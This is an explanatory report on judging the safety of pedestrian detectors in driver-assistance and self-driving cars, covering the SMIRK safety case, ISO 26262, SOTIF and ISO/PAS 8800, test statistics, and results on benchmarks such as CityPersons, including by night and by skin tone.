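# How the safety of pedestrian detection in vehicles is judged, and whether explanations help

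## What a pedestrian detector does, and how it fails in traffic

A pedestrian detector is software that takes sensor data, usually camera images, and reports where people are. Many new cars use one for pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes by itself when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, while a human does the driving. Self-driving cars also depend on a detector. Their automated driving system does all the driving within set limits, without a human watching the road.

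Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training on example images, rather than on rules an engineer wrote. The network reports a position and a score for each person, but no reason. When it misses somebody, its engineers often cannot tell why, so it is hard to predict whom it will miss next. Judging whether a detector is safe therefore requires indirect evidence from tests, crash records, crash investigations and, more recently, attempts to explain individual detections.

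### From the image to the brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole design of SMIRK, a pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) system that exists only in a driving simulator. The design shows most of the steps between a woman walking onto a country road in front of a car and the car braking.

The camera delivers images of 752 by 480 pixels, and the network has to process at least ten a second. The network, which belongs to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, divides each image into a grid of cells. For each cell, it predicts bounding boxes, which are rectangles around possible people, and gives each box a confidence score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90% chance that the box holds a person unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. Neighbouring cells often produce boxes around the same person, so the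 software removes the duplicates. SMIRK then keeps only boxes that score at least 0.448, a threshold that Borg and colleagues chose to hold false detections to about one per thousand images.

A single image doesn't show how fast a person is moving, so in a typical system a tracker links the boxes from successive images into a track of one person. It continues the track if the box is missing for a frame or two, and works out the person's walking speed and direction. The system then predicts the person's path a second or more ahead and compares it with the car's path. The braking decision usually depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to the person divided by the speed at which the gap closes.

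SMIRK tracks objects with radar before it analyses camera images. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and relative speed directly, day or night, but it shows shape only crudely. When the radar detects an object that would collide with the car in less than 4 s if both kept their speed and direction, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the network, which checks whether the object is a person. A second network then rejects detections that look too unlike the training images, and a set of simple rules rejects physically implausible ones, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If a detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

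Many self-driving cars carry lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. It supplies its own light and outlines a body much better than radar does. In the doctoral thesis *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) calls sensor fusion and tracking over time "probably mandatory" for automated driving, but leaves both out and studies single camera images because they are complicated enough on their own. Much of the research on pedestrian detectors also uses single camera images, so its error rates cover only one part of the system.

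### Hits, misses and false detections

Engineers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the true boxes around pedestrians. They measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The threshold for a match is usually 0.5. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the two share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The IoU is 0.6, so the boxes match. If the detector's box is 15 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is about 0.45 and the boxes don't match.

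A true box with a matching reported box is a hit, a true box without one is a miss, and a reported box that matches no true box is a false detection. One badly placed box can therefore count against the detector twice, as a miss and as a false detection. Feifel counts this way. Borg and colleagues count a badly placed box only as a false detection, and count a miss only when a person has no box at all, so their figures shouldn't be compared directly with Feifel's. They also point out that some of their false detections are boxes on a real pedestrian with an overlap of 0.3 or 0.4, and that braking would be right if that pedestrian were in the car's path.

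These counts depend on the threshold. Suppose ten people appear in a set of images and the detector proposes twelve boxes. Eight fit a person, with scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.71, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.35. The other four fit nobody, with scores of 0.78, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.22.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

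Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but adds false detections, and raising it does the reverse. Neither change would detect the last two people, because the detector never produced a box for them.

Reducing false detections can cause many more misses. Borg and colleagues measured this trade-off on 158,066 simulated images at distances up to 80 m by switching on a filter for unfamiliar objects while keeping the threshold fixed. False detections fell from 330 to 23, but misses rose from 210 to 2,972. The team accepted this result, which amounts to about nine new misses for each false detection removed.

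### Nineteen metres

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 m every second. If recognition and the build-up of brake pressure take 0.5 s, the car travels about 7 m before it starts to slow. Braking at 8 m/s², a firm stop on dry asphalt, takes another 12 m (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). The system must therefore recognise the woman about 19 m ahead, 1.4 s before the car would reach her.

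Each further 0.3 s of delay adds about 4 m to the stopping distance. At ten images a second, 0.3 s is three images, and a designer might well accept that delay to be surer that the person is real. But if the pedestrian is exactly 19 m away, the delay means the car hits her at about 29 km/h instead of stopping in time.

A slippery road stretches everything. Feifel assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3, which allows a deceleration of only about 2.9 m/s², adds 6 m for a reserve and the length of the car's front, and arrives at 48 m from 50 km/h. (The formula he prints gives 45 m. The point survives.)

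Sometimes a car doesn't have enough room to stop. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment every time, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away while the car was travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them.

### A driver behind the system, or nobody

How many missed pedestrians are acceptable depends on whether someone else is also watching the road. In their hazard analysis for SMIRK, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated needless braking as severe, possibly fatal, and almost impossible to control, because the car behind would hit the braking car before its driver understood what was happening. This explains why they accepted the unfavourable trade-off above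 between missed pedestrians and needless braking.

False alarms also have to be rare because a car spends nearly all its time not about to hit anyone. At ten images a second, it processes 36,000 an hour, so one false detection per thousand images would cause 36 false brakings an hour if each one reached the brakes. The radar check, the tracking and the extra filters are there to prevent this. *Vision Zero* (2019) says that designers of emergency braking systems in general aim for an extremely low rate of false alarms and accept more misses as a result.

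Automated driving systems rely less on a human driver. On the industry's scale, as described by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), the human at Level 3 may do something else but must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the human no longer needs to be involved. In June 2026, the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed letting vehicles without manual controls omit the brake pedal, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

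Suppose PAEB misses one person in ten, and an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100 people it misses. Together they miss one person in a thousand. An automated driving system has no driver to back it up, so it must achieve that rate alone. The example understates how many people PAEB and the driver would both miss, because they tend to fail in the same conditions, such as on a dark road.

False braking is still dangerous in a car without a driver, because the car behind may hit it. But an automated driving system controls the speed all along, so unlike a last-second emergency brake, it can slow early and gently while it gathers more images. *Vision Zero* makes this argument for gentler automatic braking, reasoning that if a false alarm doesn't jolt anyone, designers can tolerate more false alarms and miss fewer pedestrians.

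An automated car can also carry a separate emergency brake as a backup, which again has to balance needless braking against missed collisions. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) simulated one that waits for several consecutive laser scans before it acts. It braked needlessly in 1.1% of harmless crossings and braked in only 26,276 of 34,663 collisions that braking could have prevented. That performance may be defensible for a backup to a working driving system, but it would be very poor if the brake were the only protection.

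### The failures that matter

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) sorts perception errors by how they affect the car's behavior, which is how they affect the person in the road. A miss, or an error in distance or speed that makes a dangerous situation look safe, can keep the car from braking when it should. A false detection, or an error in distance or speed that makes a safe situation look dangerous, can make it brake unnecessarily. Most of the ways a detector can fail fall into six types.

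| Failure | Consequence | Typical triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The car does not brake | Darkness, reflective clothing, a sitting or lying posture, a body half out of view |
| Late detection | The car brakes but still hits the person | Someone stepping out from behind a parked car, dim light, small distant figures |
| Wrong position | No braking, or braking for someone on the pavement | Partial occlusion, rain on the lens |
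| Unstable class or track | The system restarts its count and brakes late | Glare, rain, a brief occlusion, a person pushing a bicycle |
| Wrong prediction of movement | Late or needless braking | A child who starts to run, an adult who stops at the kerb |
| False activation | Sudden braking with traffic behind | Shadows, guardrails, objects of roughly human shape |

The evidence of failure is strongest for darkness. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports past research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American body, which found that PAEB cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. Newer cars do better. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* gives results from the motoring association AAA in which cars avoided none of the night-time impacts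 in 2019 and 60% in 2025. But the regulator's tests still show systems struggling at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

Clothes that people wear for safety can also cause detection to fail. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), IIHS reported that reflective clothing may make pedestrians invisible to some pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) systems. AAA's results, in AASHTO Journal, ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so a driver can't assume either outcome.

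SMIRK is designed to detect only upright pedestrians, not people sitting or lying on the road. It also does worse with people at the edge of the image. Borg and colleagues call them "occluded", although the frame cuts them off, rather than an object such as a parked car. Without the extra filter, the detector found 84% of them, compared with 99.8% of all pedestrians within 50 m.

Small changes to the image can matter as much as large ones in the scene. When Feifel added a speckle of black and white pixels to a street photograph, a modern detector no longer detected the pedestrian directly in front of the car. Speckle differs from glare and rain, which also disturb the pixels, but the example shows how small a disturbance can make a detector fail. Feifel also distinguishes three kinds of false detection: boxes that sit on a person but are the wrong size, boxes that are close to a person but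 fit badly, and "ghosts" unrelated to any person. He considers ghosts the most disruptive. With the other two kinds, a benchmark may count a false detection even though the car would have braked correctly.

Unstable tracks are easy to underrate because the detector does find the object most of the time. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway and hid the lead vehicle from the car's perception system for more than 0.4 s. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking started 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The obstacle in the simulation was a vehicle, but the same 0.6 s delay in the 50 km/h example would mean hitting the woman at about 42 km/h.

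A system can track a pedestrian perfectly and still predict their path wrongly. SMIRK assumes that pedestrians walk in a straight line at constant speed, as its simulated pedestrians do. This assumption fails when a real pedestrian hesitates.

Truck drivers have told American regulators that shadows from an overpass or guardrails on a curve falsely triggered their automatic braking, Land Line reports in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. In some complaints, the truck came to a complete stop in its lane. These reports concern trucks and emergency braking in general, not pedestrian detection specifically. How long a false detection lasts also affects how serious it is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses a recorded scene with three false detections. The one that scored worst called for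 only moderate braking in any one frame, but it lasted 24 frames and the lost speed added up. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) warns that needless braking also erodes drivers' trust in automatic emergency braking, which has been compulsory on newly registered cars in the European Union since July 2024.

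### Explanations, and trust that matches the system

After a detector misses a pedestrian, the engineers have the image and a list of boxes, none of which marks that pedestrian. An explanation of a detection is information for a person about why the detector reported what it did. A common form is the saliency map, a heat map over the image that marks the pixels said to have mattered most.

Developers, regulators and operators might each want an explanation for a different purpose. Kuznietsov and colleagues expect developers to use explanations to find and fix faults. An engineer might learn that a detector relies more on the stripes of a crossing than on the body of the person walking over it. Regulators need grounds for approving a system, or for working out liability after a crash. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues had in mind an assessor, whose role is similar to a regulator's and who reads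 the safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe). They note that SMIRK's networks do not explain their outputs. Operators, who include the driver of an assisted car, the safety driver in a test vehicle and the remote staff of a self-driving fleet, need to know when to rely on the system and when to step in.

The goal should be warranted trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A driver whose PAEB has braked well on lit streets trusts it too much if they rely on it equally on an unlit road. A driver who switches off a good system after one false activation trusts it too little. Kuznietsov and colleagues hope that explanations will match users' trust to what the car can do. But a convincing heat map could just as well raise trust without making the detector more reliable, particularly if the map lacks faithfulness, meaning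 that it does not show what the detector relied on.

At 50 km/h the whole emergency lasts 1.4 s, which is too short for the driver of an assisted car to study a heat map. An explanation can therefore help the driver only beforehand, by teaching them where the system is weak. Engineers and regulators work from recordings, so they do not have this time limit.

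## Safety requirements and the argument that a detector meets them

Before a carmaker sells a car with PAEB, its engineers have to argue that the detector misses few enough people. They set out their claims and evidence in a safety case, and an assessor who did not build the system checks it. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) determine which dangers the argument has to cover. For years, the main standard did not cover the danger that a network works as designed and still misses somebody, which matters a great deal for detectors.

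### When nothing is broken

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, defines functional safety as "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behavior" of electrical and electronic systems. In an essay in Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel's *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), Markus Borg, the SMIRK study's lead author, explains how engineers apply the standard. They list the hazards, or system states that might lead to an accident. They look for the causes of these hazards and write safety requirements to address them. Then they trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

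A pedestrian detector can miss someone without a malfunction such as a loose camera cable. For example, a network can receive a clear image of a woman in dark clothes and fail to detect her even though the processor did every multiplication correctly, the program has no bug, and the weights are the ones that training produced.

The standard's methods are also poor at finding this weakness. A reviewer can read the program that runs the network, but the network's behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, and even SMIRK's small detector has about 7.5 million of them. Coverage tests check that every branch of a program has run at least once, but they reveal little here because a single image runs through almost the whole network. Borg concludes that neither code review nor coverage testing applies directly to neural networks.

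ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that arise even when nothing has failed. It calls their source a functional insufficiency. Developers look for the conditions that trigger each hazard, such as low sun or a pedestrian's unusual posture, and test the system in them. They also search for hazardous situations that nobody has listed, and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. If the remaining risk is too high, they must change the system and repeat the process. ISO published SOTIF as a full standard in 2022, though Borg and colleagues describe it as a draft.

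The newest document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies the same thinking to the parts of a car that use AI, and covers wrong outputs from a working model as well as design errors and hardware faults. It describes properties of an AI system that developers can use to build a safety argument. But ISO deliberately left out the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, which nearly all pedestrian detectors use.

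ISO is revising two of the three documents. It has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but ISO has sent its members a draft of Part 6, which covers software, for comment. The ballot on the draft of Part 8 is dated 14 October 2026.

None of these documents sets a limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues applied the development cycle from ISO/PAS 8800 to a detector that stops a factory robot when a person comes near. They consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the model at the outset, so they start with an incomplete specification and improve it as testing exposes weaknesses. In the meantime, they write, the training data represent the specification, which would mean that the specification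 leaves out any kind of person missing from the data.

### From a crossing to the training images

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues from the car-parts maker Bosch and the University of York tried to write the specification. They considered a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with no driver to correct a missed detection. They first set the operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for) as British roads in daylight, in variable weather. They then derived requirements in steps, starting from the hazard and ending with the images.

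| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not stop for a person on the crossing |
| Vehicle | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing |
| Detector: performance | From 50 m away, find everyone on or within 1 m of the crossing; miss a person in at most one frame in five; place them within 50 cm |
| Detector: robustness | Do this everywhere in the operational design domain, and despite defined faults such as a scratched lens |
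| Data | Use images that are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced |

The 50 m comes from the team's estimate of the braking distance, which assumed that a car at 60 km/h loses 20 km/h every second and needs about 50 m to stop. Such a car would stop in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, so it needs only 25 m. The team may have multiplied the three seconds by the full 60 km/h, which gives 50 m. The mistake is on the safe side, since the extra 25 m leaves 1.5 s for recognising the person before the car has to brake.

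The allowance of one missed frame in five depends on the component that receives the detections, which ignores changes lasting a single frame, so an isolated miss does no harm. The 50 cm tolerance is a judgement about what safety margin is sufficient. If a labelled box in the training images leaves out an outstretched arm, a detector could appear to place the pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position when its error is larger, so every box must contain the whole body and be at most 10% larger than necessary.

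Gauerhof and colleagues then checked a public collection of driving videos, JAAD, against the data requirements. The format of the images and the position of the camera passed. Most of the rest did not:

- The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so some British types of crossing are missing.
- They show nobody running, nobody with an umbrella and no visibly disabled people, and they contain no fog.
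- Most of the pedestrians are very close to the car, although the detector has to find them at 50 m.
- The documentation does not explain how anyone checked the labels.

A detector trained on JAAD did badly on small figures. The team measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of people missed over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 8% for unobstructed people 100 to 200 pixels tall, 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall, and 62% for small figures who were more than three-quarters hidden. These rates describe single images, so they don't show whether the detector meets the requirement to miss a person in no more than one frame in five. The team lacked the software to test that requirement. It also had no images from worn cameras. The study shows how to derive a list of requirements from a hazard, but it doesn't present a detector that meets them.

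The list's requirements for complete data are also too vague for an assessor to check, because they call for a "sufficient" range of pedestrians, distances and weather.

### SMIRK's safety case

Borg and colleagues adapted these requirements for SMIRK and deliberately removed that word. For example, their images had to show pedestrians 10 to 100 m away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h. They organised the work with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, independent verification, and integration into the vehicle. Each stage ends in an argument, and the six stages together produce 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

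All this was for a very small operational design domain. SMIRK operates on a single-lane country road at no more than 70 km/h, in clear weather with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The team produced the images in a simulator, placing each of eight human figures in 616 scenarios. Three figures were used for training, two for the developers' own tests, and three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company not involved in developing the network ran the verification. Keeping both the figures and the engineers separate is good practice, since a network can do well on people it has already seen without having learned to recognise others.

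The main results on the verification images are below. The filter is the second network that rejects detections unlike the training images.

| Requirement as first written | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

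Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets every requirement, but in their results section they judge the last requirement against a limit of 3%, when the requirement itself allows 1%. Neither version meets all the requirements as first written, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the detector with the filter misses people in too many sequences.

The filter compresses the part of the image inside a detected box into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it rebuilds familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly, and SMIRK rejects a box when the error is too large. The filter rejected every cube and pyramid that the team sent across the road. It also rejected some people, which raised the number of misses across all distances from 74 to 87 for the woman, from 4,126 to 4,329 for the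 child, and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker.

The men in the training images wore casual or business clothes, and the filter was apparently less likely to accept a man dressed for roadworks as a pedestrian, although road workers are often on the road. The published tables give no separate miss rate for the road worker within 50 m, but the other totals imply about 2,600 misses in some 30,000 images. That is close to 9%, above the limit of 7%, but it is not visible in the average over the three pedestrian figures. The team ran a separate check for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case, but reported none for the worker.

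SMIRK also never reverses the filter's rejection of an object, whatever later images contain, so one bad frame can cancel the braking for good. The tests of the complete system showed no sign of this problem. They covered 25 scenarios with pedestrians, which the team selected from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. Four of the 25 scenarios included the construction worker. The team ran each scenario a second time with small random changes, and SMIRK braked for him in all eight runs, but eight runs are too few to rule out a failure of this size.

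SMIRK's developers acknowledge other limits and insist that nobody should put it in a real vehicle. Their earlier work found that similar scenarios can give considerably different results in another simulator. All the simulated pedestrians share one radar signature. The simulated world also contains only what a script puts there, so the network has seen almost none of the many things on real roads that it could mistake for a person.

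The 93% figure is also less well justified than it looks. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed by testing that SMIRK could reach it. The steps from hazard to requirement are clear enough, but Borg and colleagues did not derive the figure from the number of crashes that would be tolerable.

### What explanations would give an assessor

SMIRK's networks do not explain their outputs, although Borg and colleagues regard explainability as particularly important to a safety argument. With no explanations to offer, they scored the network by plain overlap between boxes rather than more elaborate measures, partly because an assessor can follow overlap more easily.

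Borg, in an essay in Greenyer and colleagues, explains that an assessor of ordinary software can trace a safety requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. When the requirement depends on a neural network, it isn't clear what to trace it to. Borg lists as candidates the code that calls the network, the trained model, its architecture, its individual weights, and particular training images, and suspects that assessors might need several of these. He argues that nobody will certify such a system before engineers can explain why it is safe.

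An explanation of this kind would cover the whole network, not just one detection as a heat map does. It would let an assessor judge cases that nobody tested. If engineers could show that the detector relies on the outline of a body and largely ignores clothing, the assessor would have some reason to expect it to detect a construction worker. Without that evidence, the assessor has only the test results and has to hope that the pedestrians in the tests resemble everyone else. Feifel designed his detectors with this use in mind.

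Three years after the essay, Borg and his colleagues completed a safety case without any such explanation. This shows it can be done, at least for a research system that no authority had to approve.

### Thirty thousand pedestrians

If the safety argument depends on test results, there must be enough of them. Suppose a detector misses a fraction *p* of the people it encounters. An encounter is one approach to one person, and a miss means that the detector does not report the person in time to brake. The chance of no miss is 1 − *p* in one encounter and (1 − *p*)ⁿ in *n* independent encounters.

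Now suppose a test of *n* encounters produces no misses at all. The true rate could still be above zero, because a poor detector can be lucky. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which such a clean run would have less than a 5% chance. The limit lies where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Zero misses in *n* encounters therefore support a miss rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To claim fewer than one miss in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If one miss occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 encounters in total.

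A team that staged 20 encounters every working day would need about six years to reach 30,000. The result would hold only for the mixture of conditions in the test. If 1% of the encounters took place in the dark, those 300 would support a bound of only 1 in 100 for dark roads. Strictly speaking, the result would also hold only for the version of the network tested, because retraining may change which people the network misses. Legal test procedures stage a small number of encounters with dummies, so they cannot by themselves support a bound close to the one from 30,000 encounters.

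### Why frames don't count as encounters

The formula requires independent trials, and successive images of one pedestrian are not independent. A camera that records ten images a second collects 30,000 of them in 50 minutes, but they cannot be counted as 30,000 trials. In a tenth of a second, a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm, while their clothes, their build, the light and most of the background stay the same. A network always gives the same output for the same image, and usually a similar output for a similar one, so if it misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. Borg and colleagues kept all the images of a sequence together when they divided their training data, because they considered neighbouring frames almost identical.

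Two detectors that each miss pedestrians 10% of the time have the same per-frame results but can differ in safety. If the first detector's misses are independent from frame to frame, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing a person in five given consecutive frames, and a tracker can bridge shorter gaps. If the second misses the same one person in ten in every frame and always detects the rest, a car relying on it will fail to brake for one pedestrian in ten.

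In SMIRK's results, misses clustered strongly. Without the filter, the detector missed 210 of about 152,000 images of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, about three of the 152,395 five-image sequences would have contained two or more, but 201 did.

Statisticians have a standard correction for correlated frames. If each encounter supplies *m* frames, and misses in any two of them have correlation *ρ*, then *n* frames count as only *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. SMIRK's verification set has 202,712 pedestrian images from 1,848 scenarios, or about 110 per scenario. If the correlation were 0.5, a value assumed for illustration, they would count as about 3,700 independent images.

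Even that is generous, because the same three figures walk along the same sunlit road in all 1,848 scenarios. The claim that the detector recognises people of unfamiliar appearance therefore rests on a sample of three. The shortcut 3/*n* doesn't work for such a small *n*, but the exact formula shows that, with no failures among three figures, the detector could still fail on as many as 63% of unfamiliar figures. The results for the construction worker also suggest that, with the filter on, the detector did not succeed on all three.

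### Situations nobody thought of

A safety case is valuable because it lets others check the argument. Anyone who reads SMIRK's published tables can find the relaxed limit and the 2,600 misses of the construction worker. Such openness is unusual. Borg and colleagues believed theirs was the first complete and fully open safety case for a machine-learning component in driver assistance, and they report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

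Situations that nobody listed are much harder to deal with. SOTIF requires developers to search for them, but a simulator that runs only scripted events is poorly suited to finding them. The 3/*n* rule cannot replace this search, because it applies only to situations like those in the sample. A safety case therefore has to assume that the operational design domain describes the road well enough and that the car stays inside it. Gauerhof and colleagues assume, for instance, that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. They also assume that the car switches to a safe state or to manual driving whenever it leaves the intended conditions, and they leave the safety of that switch to a separate argument.

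SMIRK handles unfamiliar input with the filter, which examines only boxes that the detector has already reported, so it cannot catch a person the detector misses. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not tell simple shapes from pedestrians, so the team restricted it to the boxes.

When the filter finds something unfamiliar, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the car to the driver. Borg and colleagues call this acceptable, and it is defensible for driver assistance as long as the driver is watching the road. The same argument would not work for an automated driving system, because a car with no driver would keep moving towards a person it did not recognise.

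## Tests on recorded images

Most of what researchers know about how often detectors miss people, and which people they miss, comes from testing them on photographs. A benchmark is a fixed set of street photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian, and a fixed rule for scoring a detector's boxes against theirs. CityPersons, the most widely used, shows German streets in daylight. EuroCity Persons covers 31 cities in 12 European countries, by day and at night, and BDD100k covers American streets.

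### One number from a curve

The matching rule is usually the 0.5 overlap described earlier, and each reported box can match only one person. Most published scores on CityPersons cover only its "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall with at least 65% of the body visible.

To score a detector, an evaluator lowers its threshold step by step and plots the miss rate against the number of false detections per image. A lower curve means a better detector. The log-average miss rate (LAMR) reads the curve at nine points, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from one false detection in a hundred images to one in every image. It is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

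LAMR = exp[(ln MR₁ + ln MR₂ + … + ln MR₉) / 9]

An invented detector might have this curve:

| False detections per image | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (%) | 30 | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Its LAMR is 11.3%, while the ordinary average of the nine rates is 13.9%. Because LAMR averages the logarithms of the rates, the same proportional reduction at any of the nine points lowers the score by the same amount. Halving the miss rate from 30% to 15% at the strictest point lowers the score to 10.5%, and so does halving it from 4% to 2% at the laxest point, although the first change finds 15 more people in every hundred and the second finds only two more.

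The score covers nine thresholds, but a car runs at only one, which may fall outside the score's range. SMIRK's limit, for example, is about one false detection per thousand images, which is ten times stricter than the strictest point in the score.

### The best scores

In the thesis he defended in December 2025, Feifel still lists F2DNet, a detector from 2022, as the best on the reasonable subset. His own baseline detector comes within 0.1 points of it. CSP is an older design that many later studies use for comparison.

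| LAMR on CityPersons (%) | Reasonable subset | At least 90% visible | 65–90% visible | Under 65% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2DNet | 8.7 | – | – | 32.6 |
| Feifel's baseline | 8.8 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 41.6 |
| CSP | 11.0 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 49.3 |

F2DNet and Feifel's baseline have the same main score, but their scores differ by nine points on people who are more than a third hidden, such as someone stepping out from behind a parked car.

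Detectors also do worse on people who are farther away. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained eleven detectors on each of four backbones (the part of the network that extracts features from the image). With the best backbone, the average LAMR was 3.8% for clearly visible people within about 22 m and 9.0% for those farther away. These figures are somewhat too low, because the team chose the version of each network that did best on the same images it used for the reported scores.

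*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test, which ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 8.1% of them at a score threshold of 0.5 and 1.2% when every box counted. The 1.2% is less impressive than it looks because these miss rates don't account for the number of false detections.

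*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports separate day and night results for eight detectors on CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100k. Cascade R-CNN was again among the best, missing 4.5% of adults by day and 6.8% at night. The average miss rate across all eight doubled, from 19% by day to 38% at night.

### Other streets, other hours

A detector may do well on CityPersons because it has learned to recognise people, or partly because it has learned what German streets look like through one particular camera. Researchers can find out by testing it on images from somewhere else.

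Li and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test. They tested four general detectors, which find many kinds of object, and four pedestrian specialists, whose designers had reported results on CityPersons. Over all the daytime images, the specialist CSP missed 29% of adults. On the daytime images from BDD100k alone, it missed 56% of light-skinned and 60% of dark-skinned people. Faster R-CNN, a general detector, missed 4.5% of adults over all the daytime images, and 5.4% of light-skinned and 3.1% of dark-skinned people in those from BDD100k. CSP's higher miss rate on BDD100k probably comes from what it learned, since Faster R-CNN's results suggest that American streets are not much harder in themselves.

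CityPersons has no night images. After dark, the four specialists again did worse than the general detectors, missing between 50% and 73% of adults, compared with 7% to 19%.

The comparison is uneven because most of the general detectors use larger networks, and Li and colleagues did not hold false detections equal, which favors detectors that report more boxes. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found a similar pattern on EuroCity Persons, where three specialists missed 36% to 44% of people at a threshold of 0.5. Their Cascade R-CNN did much better, possibly because it came from a project that trains detectors on several large collections before training them on pedestrian data. But they scored detectors on EuroCity's training images as well as its validation images, so any detector trained on EuroCity would have been tested on many images it had already trained on.

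A carmaker can learn little from a published CityPersons score about how well a car will detect pedestrians in Arizona or after dark in winter.

### Noise, blur and rain

In Feifel's thesis, a detector misses the pedestrian directly ahead in a CityPersons image with artificial noise added. This single example shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often. Feifel expects twilight and motion blur to cause serious changes in the pixels too, and the safety argument he sketches lists robustness as unresolved.

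A robustness test measures how a detector's performance changes as images are increasingly degraded. The evaluator adds increasing amounts of noise, blur or artificial rain to every image in a benchmark and scores the detector at each level. Because the same people appear in the clean and altered images, any extra misses must come from the alteration. However, artificial rain may not match what a camera records in real rain, because it leaves out the wet lens, the reflections on the road and the umbrellas.

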